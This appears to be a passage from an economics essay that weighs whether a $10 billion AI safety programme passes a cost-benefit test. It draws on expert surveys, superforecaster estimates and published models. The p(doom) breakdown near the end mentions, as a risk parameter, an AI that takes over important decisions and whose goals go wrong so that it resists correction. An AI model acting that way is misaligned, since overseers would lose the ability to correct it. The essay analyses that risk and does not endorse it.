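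Individual researchers have also given much higher figures over much shorter periods, though those who do so publicly are not a random sample. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent over the same period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes some higher estimates, such as an OpenAI employee's 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

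### What forecasters say

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, put the risk much lower than experts do. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38 percent, about an eighth as high (Growiec and Prettner 2026, *The Economics of p(doom)*).

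The institute has since asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their estimates as 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. If the added risk is spread evenly between those dates, the total over the next ten years is about 0.8 percent. This isn't directly comparable to Ord's 1.05 percent, because it includes disasters that kill as few as about 800 million people, while Shulman and Thornley count only those that kill at least 5 billion. The risk of a catastrophe that large must be lower than 0.8 percent, but we can't tell from the experts' answers how much lower.

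Growiec and Prettner cite a warning that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can safely predict survival because nobody will be around to collect points if they are wrong. This is a reason to suspect that forecasts of extinction risk are too low, just as the surveys' low response rate might make their estimates too high.

AI models now produce forecasts too, and those are no easier to interpret. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the institute's panel of models puts the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a figure of 10 percent. That matches the surveyed researchers' latest median, but the match would be much less impressive if the models'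 training data included reports of the surveys.

The table shows what share of the AI risk a $10 billion programme would have to remove under some of these estimates, using the cautious figures and counting only people alive today.

| Estimate of AI risk | Risk per decade | Share to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within a decade (Hinton) | 10% | 0.02% |
| 10% in a century, mostly within 20 years | about 4% | 0.05% |
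| 10% in a century, spread evenly (Ord) | 1.05% | 0.2% |
| 3% this century, spread evenly (tournament experts) | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.38% this century, spread evenly (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 4% |

The required shares are somewhat too high where the estimate is for extinction, because extinction would kill everyone rather than five-ninths of the population. But the share in the last row may be too low if superforecasters expect most of the danger to come late in the century.

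The estimates differ by a factor of 200, but the AI items could pass the cost-benefit test even on the superforecasters' figure. Somebody who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone can support spending $10 billion if she thinks it would remove a twenty-fifth of the risk. The case for the whole package is less robust, because eliminating an AI risk of only 0.05 percent per decade would still leave the package short of the required 0.077 percentage points. The pandemic and nuclear items would have to supply the rest.

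### Can a government use numbers like these?

Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. Most forecasts that governments rely on come from a tested method or a record of similar events, and forecasts of extinction from AI have neither. The paper also objects on grounds of legitimacy that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Contractualists should find this second objection appealing.

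The first objection is correct about the evidence, but a break-even calculation doesn't require a precise forecast. An official only has to decide whether the programme would reduce the risk by more or less than 0.0019 points, and declining to fund it amounts to deciding that the reduction would be smaller.

The objection about legitimacy is stronger when a policy burdens people more. A $30 tax is a small burden, and governments spend that much on plenty of research with unpredictable results. Delaying a technology that might cure people is a much larger burden, and a patient who doubts the forecasts could reasonably ask for better evidence than a survey with a 10 percent response rate.

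### How far does money reduce the risk?

The evidence on this is much thinner, and people often confuse it with evidence about the size of the risk.

Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove about 5 percent of the 1.85 percent risk they derive from Ord, and their best estimate of 0.5 points would remove about 27 percent. If the AI research achieved nothing, the programme's other measures would have to remove about 12 percent of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war to reach 0.1 points, and about 61 percent to reach 0.5. Shulman and Thornley think Ord's 3 percent understates the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people, and a higher chance would lower both shares. A 12 percent reduction is believable for $390 billion. The higher estimate is believable only if the pandemic and nuclear measures are extraordinarily effective or $10 billion of research would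 remove a large part of the danger from AI.

Jones acknowledges his uncertainty more openly. In his simulations, the share of the risk that money could remove ranges from zero to 100 percent, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate between zero and 99 percent of that share. He treats every value in these ranges as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but his average result depends on the endpoints he chose.

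He also gives a condition for when a country should spend nothing:

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of that risk is measured in years of GDP. In his baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so a country should spend. If the money were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The mismatch of units in his model affects this condition too, because with consistent units the factor of 10 drops out and the baseline product is only 0.3.

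A small programme also falls short under Jones's baseline assumptions. Spending $10 billion, about 0.03 percent of a year's GDP, would lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 900,000, roughly a tenth of the reduction the AI items need to pass. Raising only effectiveness to the top of its range increases the reduction to about 1 in 135,000, which is still too small. The programme passes if every input is at the top of its range, where the reduction is about 1 in 34,000.

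But his curve is a poor guide to small sums. It makes the first billion dollars only slightly more useful than the hundredth billion. That is convenient for studying budgets of several percent of GDP, but it is unlikely to be true of a research field, where funders can start with the most promising projects. If returns fall quickly, a small programme does much better than the curve implies.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but raises two questions about its assumed effectiveness of 0.01. He notes that during Covid-19 people knew they were giving up economic activity to avoid infection, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. He also asks whether a government that can't put a probability on disaster should be ambiguity-averse, that is, judge each policy by the worst probabilities it considers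 plausible.

This can be an argument for spending more, depending on what the government considers plausible. If one possibility is that the risk is high and safety research is useless, that is the worst case whatever the government spends, so it does best by keeping the money. Extreme caution about the size of the risk favours the programme only if the government is confident that the programme would work.

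### Expert judgement about mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is one of the few attempts to ask experts how much mitigation would help. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if things went on as usual. They put only five above 10 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic measures, among them cyberattacks and the concentration of power. All 24 were still above 5 percent in that scenario, according to IDM.

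So the experts think ordinary measures would help. But the study counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a costly enough cyberattack would qualify without killing anyone. The study also doesn't show how much risk a given budget would remove. A risk would leave its list whether it fell from 20 percent to 9 percent or only from 11 percent to 9 percent.

Growiec and Prettner offer a way to see where research could make a difference. They break the probability of doom into four parts: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that if its goals start out well, they later go wrong and it resists correction (p₄). Then

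p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Alignment research works mainly on p₃ and p₄. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is about 19 percent, and lowering p₃ by one percentage point lowers p(doom) by about 0.125 points. To match the superforecasters' p(doom) of 0.38 percent, Growiec and Prettner set p₁ at 20 percent and the others at 10 percent. The same improvement in p₃ then lowers p(doom) by only 0.018 points, a seventh as much, because the research is wasted if AI never arrives or never takes over, which is more likely under these numbers. Growiec and Prettner made up both sets of inputs as illustrations, and they know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. Without such estimates, and without knowing how far a billion dollars would lower p₃, we can't use the formula to tell whether a programme breaks even.

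They nonetheless conclude that there is "alarming underinvestment" in AI safety, because a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction. That establishes how much a reduction in risk would be worth, but not that spending money can achieve one.

### What governments and companies already spend

Jones also thinks the world is very likely underinvesting in reducing AI risk, but he gives no figure for current spending. Current spending matters because another billion dollars would reduce risk by less if others have already funded the best projects.

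At his effectiveness of 0.01, spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The AI items cost $1 billion a year. If that doubled what the world now spends, the risk would fall by about 0.7 percent of its current level, more than three times the 0.2 percent required on Ord's even spread. If the world already spent $10 billion a year, the same money would lower the risk by only about 0.1 percent, and the programme would fail. The programme passes if the world now spends less than about $5 billion a year.

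The only existing AI safety spending that Shulman and Thornley mention is $20 million in grants from the National Science Foundation in 2023. The programme would pass easily if total spending were close to $20 million, but that figure leaves out philanthropy, other governments and whatever AI companies spend on the safety of their own systems. Lashkari put total AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year. If 2 percent of that went to reducing catastrophic risk, it would come to $6 billion, which is already above the threshold.

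Whether it does depends partly on what counts as safety spending. A company that trains its model to follow instructions improves the product and perhaps makes it safer, so an accountant could record the expense as product development or as safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety as a separate purchase. Public money could still be worth more than the totals suggest if it pays for work that companies neglect. Jones notes that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

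The $10 billion is only a guess from before 2025, and Shulman and Thornley don't itemize it. If useful research on the newest systems cost ten times as much, each American's share would be about $303, and the programme would have to remove about 0.019 percentage points of risk, or nearly 2 percent of the AI risk if Ord's estimate is spread evenly.
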